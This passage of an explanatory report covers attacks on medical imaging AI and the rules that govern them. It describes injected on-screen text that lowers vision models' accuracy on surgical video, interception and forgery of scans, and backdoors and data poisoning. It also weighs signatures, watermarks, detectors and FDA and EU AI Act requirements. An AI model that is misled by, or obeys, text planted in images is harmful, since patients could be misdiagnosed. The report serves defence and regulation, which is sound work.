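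In the bleeding tests, the text stated a false finding, so a model could err by believing it without obeying any command. Text that imitates the device information on a surgical screen is harder to notice than an obvious caption. On clips with real bleeding, it lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as the caption did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. Asking the models to reason step by step made o4-mini-high more vulnerable to the caption and Qwen less vulnerable. Each test used ten clips, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

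A surgeon watching the same screen would see the blood. The danger grows if only the model is monitoring the screen, or if people rely on it to catch what they miss. Software could search images for unexpected words, but deleting all text would also remove the names, side markers and measurements that scans and surgical screens normally show.

### Securing the network

Encryption between the scanner, the archive and the radiologist's computer would have stopped the hospital interception. Many hospitals can't switch it on everywhere because some older equipment doesn't support it. Some hospitals also assume that an archive with no direct internet connection doesn't need it, although an intruder can reach the archive through other computers in the building.

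Encrypted transfer doesn't protect a scan from someone who has broken into the archive. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) cites studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of archives exposed to the internet, with the numbers rising over time. It recommends basic measures such as separating medical devices from office computers and giving each user only the access they need. These measures make attacks harder, including adding hidden text, but they don't stop a patient or doctor from forging a scan before submitting it.

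### Signing each scan

A digital signature makes changes to a scan detectable anywhere between the scanner and the radiologist. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's software checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a pixel. A forger who controls the archive could replace an unsigned fingerprint along with the image, but can't produce a new signature without the secret key.

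DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already provides for such signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had never seen them in use in a hospital archive, even though some suppliers offered them. One reason is that the standard leaves the choice to manufacturers. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), a product that creates and checks signatures "may claim" to meet the signature rules, and even then has to check incoming signatures only "wherever possible". An expert quoted by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging said hospitals couldn't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers hadn't built them in.

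Signatures also take work and bring little immediate benefit. Someone has to install a certificate and a secret key on each scanner and keep them secure. The signature is useless unless the archive preserves it and the viewing software checks it, and the scanner, archive and viewing software may come from three different companies. As long as most genuine scans have no signature, a missing one isn't evidence of tampering, so a forger can remove it. A hospital or insurer could change this by refusing unsigned scans, but it would have to turn away images from every clinic with older equipment.

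Like a plain fingerprint, a signature can't reveal changes made before signing, so an intruder who controls the scanner's computer could alter the image first. Tordjman and colleagues still recommended signatures linked to the technologist who takes the image, along with invisible watermarks, in 2026.

A *watermark* is a faint signal hidden in the image itself. Tampering damages the signal, and the damage can show that the image was changed and where. But a watermark also adds noise to scans, where faint details matter, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one.

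### Recognising a forgery

For scans without a signature, software can look for traces of forgery. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that was trained on fakes from twelve generators and outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. Chen and colleagues' detector must mark the suspicious area before it classifies an image as real or fake, so a radiologist can check its reasoning against the image.

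Such detectors are trained to recognize traces left by particular image generators, so they may miss forgeries from a new one. Methods for detecting forged photographs don't always work on medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one that looks for breaks in a camera's noise pattern, but it failed on their CT scans because the scanner's calculations change the noise. Chen and colleagues have published their detector, so a forger could keep editing an image until it passes.

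Radiologists can also compare a scan with earlier ones, a check that doesn't depend on such traces. If a nodule was there last year and has vanished without treatment, a radiologist has reason to ask why. An added nodule is harder to recognise as fake because real ones also appear between scans, and Mirsky and colleagues found that their program could imitate a tumour's growth from one scan to the next. An intruder in the archive could also alter the old scans, unless the hospital keeps a copy offline.

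The evidence for such comparisons is weak. Wang and colleagues showed their radiologists each fake they had missed next to a real X-ray, and asked which was which. Detection improved, but guessing alone would have caught half of these fakes. The real X-ray also came from a different patient. Nobody in these studies tested the most direct check, which is to scan the patient again on a machine the intruder doesn't control. A second scan costs money and, with CT, exposes the patient to more radiation, but these are small drawbacks when the patient is about to have part of a lung removed.

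## What do regulators require developers to show about attacks?

Neither US nor EU law sets a minimum level of resistance to attack for spam filters, machine translators or diagnostic models. Developers of medical software must document its security before selling it. Developers of ordinary spam filters and machine translators have no comparable duty, even though criminals attack email every day and nobody has confirmed an attack on a clinical model. The rules depend mainly on the harm a failure could do, and much less on how often attacks occur.

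### American law and FDA advice

The main binding rule in the United States is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker might exploit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a USB port as a way to connect, so the section covers almost all imaging software.

Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. It must release patches on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance" of security, but the law doesn't define that phrase for a model that an attacker can fool without breaking into any system.

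Two FDA guidance documents describe what the agency would like developers to show. Neither is binding, and the word "should" in them marks a recommendation. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the final version of the FDA's general security guidance, is dated 3 February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* reports that the changes were largely to match a new quality-management regulation.

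The other document, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals directly with attacks on models but is still a draft. In July 2026, the FDA still labelled it "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and on 1 October moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027.

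In the draft, the FDA names data poisoning, evasion and backdoors among the risks. It suggests adversarial training against evasion and asks developers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy. Its suggestions against poisoning include searching the data for anomalies and using digital fingerprints to detect changes.

The tests listed in the draft are less specific, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum. Fuzz testing feeds the product malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An adversarial X-ray is a valid file, so a product could pass this test and still misdiagnose every attacked image. Penetration testers try to break into the product as an attacker would. They could also attack the model, but the draft doesn't require it.

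The FDA may eventually issue separate advice for products built on generative models. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026, but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper sets no current expectations. The FDA currently has no settled advice specifically for a model that might follow instructions hidden as text in a scan.

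### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components or adversarial examples. The Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are established, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

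The EU's AI Act classes a medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess it and the device either is an AI system or uses one as a safety component. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually needs such an assessment. The same body checks the AI Act's requirements, and the manufacturer can put the evidence for both laws in one set of documents. Device law already requires general IT security, so Article 15 of the AI Act mainly adds a requirement to protect against attacks on the model itself.

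These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second group includes imaging devices, for which the duties were originally due to apply a year earlier.

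In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Article 15's requirements would then apply to devices only through further rules under device law.

### Spam filters and translators

Ordinary spam filters and translators are not high-risk, because they are neither regulated products of this kind nor listed as sensitive uses. Protecting a power company's mail doesn't by itself make a filter high-risk, because the Act's introductory notes don't count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

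The rules are less clear for machine translation when an authority uses it to decide on someone's rights. Examining asylum claims is on the list, but the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work, and the notes give the translation of initial documents as an example. A program that translates an applicant's letter for an official would therefore probably be exempt, unless it also judged whether the applicant was telling the truth. That seems too lenient, since a single verb translated as its opposite could decide the case and the official may have no way to notice the error.

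Other laws fill part of the gap. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose general security duties on much of the software sold in the Union, but it sets no minimum score for resisting evasion or poisoning. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. That testing focuses on large-scale dangers, and a model could pass it but still follow an instruction hidden in a letter it was translating.

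In the United States, no comparable federal rule requires developers of ordinary spam filters or translation systems to test them against attacks. A 2024 health department rule instead required hospitals to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. This review can catch a wrong dose whether an attack or a mistake caused it.

### What NIST adds

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST classifies attacks by when they happen and what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It covers conventional and generative models, and also describes defences and their limits.

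The FDA's draft list is less orderly than NIST's categories. It puts evasion, a kind of attack, beside performance drift, which an attack can cause but which also happens when a hospital's patients change. A developer who used only the FDA's list might miss the difference between an outsider who can submit a few images and an employee who can copy the model's parameters. NIST's categories make it easier to state which attacker a test represents.

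NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and contains no required tests or minimum scores. NIST doesn't approve medical devices.

### One chest X-ray product

Suppose a company has built a program that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The program takes the images from a hospital's archive, and a radiologist also reads every X-ray. The company plans to retrain the model once a year.

In the United States, the company would probably apply through the 510(k) route, by showing that its program is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The FDA has rejected a petition to exempt some radiology detection software from this route, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The table shows the main evidence on attacks that the company would need.

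| Evidence | Required by US law | Recommended by the FDA | Required by the AI Act from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A documented threat model | An assessment of foreseeable risks |
| Attack tests | Checks that the design meets its requirements | Fuzz and penetration tests, among others | Tests suited to the product's purpose |
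| Updates | Patches for security flaws | A description of how updates reach the device | A new assessment after a substantial change |
| Monitoring | A plan for finding security flaws, and reports of serious injuries | Tracking of the model's performance | A monitoring plan, and reports of serious incidents |

The threat model lists who might attack and how. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter the data on it. This assumption is realistic, since Mirsky and colleagues intercepted scans from a waiting room in an experiment. The company would also consider an employee who changes training labels and a supplier whose pre-trained network contains a backdoor.

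A developer should rank possible attacks by how easily someone could carry them out, because in the FDA's view nobody can calculate the probability of a cyberattack from past incidents. A developer that relied on the record of confirmed attacks on diagnostic models would put the risk at zero.

For evasion, the company could test its model with white-box attacks and then with transferred ones. For poisoning, it could copy its training X-rays, add a mark and a false label to 1% of the copies, and see whether its data checks find them. It could also give attacked images to radiologists working with the program and measure how often they follow its wrong answer. No rule specifically requires any of these three tests. The FDA recommends that penetration test reports describe the testers' independence and the test's scope, length, methods and findings. The same format would suit reports on attacks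 against the model.

A model is harder to update than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code without affecting anything else, but retraining a model to resist an attack may change its answers for ordinary patients. A company can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the company can then make those changes without a new application each time.

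In its general security guidance, the FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone among those unlikely to affect security, and asks for less security documentation for them. This is a weak point because retraining might seem to qualify, even though one round of training on poisoned X-rays can plant a backdoor without changing the structure. The company should therefore repeat its attack tests after every retraining.

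Once the product is on sale, US law requires the company to look for security flaws and to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA generally doesn't require a 510(k) application to include a plan for tracking the model's accuracy, though it encourages companies to have one. Such tracking would probably miss an attack on a single patient. The company could investigate that kind of attack more easily if the hospital kept signed originals of its scans.

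Much of this evidence might not be required if an insurer used similar software only to check claims. US device law covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment, not for deciding whether to pay a bill. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes setting prices for health insurance, but apparently not a private insurer's check of a claim. The imaging models that people have the clearest financial motive to fool may therefore be ones that nobody had to test against such attacks.

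### Should everyone have to pass the same test?

Neither the FDA nor the AI Act sets a minimum *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. They also do not specify which attacks to use or how large a perturbation to permit.

These choices can decide the result. The true robust accuracy counts only images that no permitted change can turn into a mistake. A test tries some of those changes, so

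true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

for the images tested. Suppose one attack fools a model on 200 of 1,000 X-rays, and a stronger one fools it on those and 300 more (the numbers are invented). The same model scores 80% on the first test and 50% on the second. A required minimum of 75% would mean nothing unless the rule also named the attack.

The first argument for a fixed test is that developers who choose their own attacks have a reason to choose weak ones. Even researchers with no product to sell have used attacks that were too weak. With a common test, hospitals could compare products, small companies would know in advance what they had to do, and anyone could repeat the test after an update to see whether the model had got worse.

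One argument against requiring a set test is that developers would design their products to pass it. A defence can stop every attack in a published test and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence. A test limited to tiny pixel changes would also miss forged tumours, visible patches and hidden text. Regulators also update their documents slowly, while a new attack can appear at any time. The FDA published its draft 21 months ago and still hasn't finished it.

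A pass mark could also harm patients. Many developers would probably meet it through adversarial training, which would make their programs somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. That trade-off is a poor one when a radiologist checks every answer, but more reasonable when the program decides alone and its users gain from a wrong answer.

Requiring a common test without a pass mark would make more sense. Every developer would publish the results alongside the model's ordinary accuracy, and independent testers would then design attacks for each product and its defences. Designing these attacks would cost more than running a standard program, so regulators could reserve them for products that work without a doctor or decide who gets paid.
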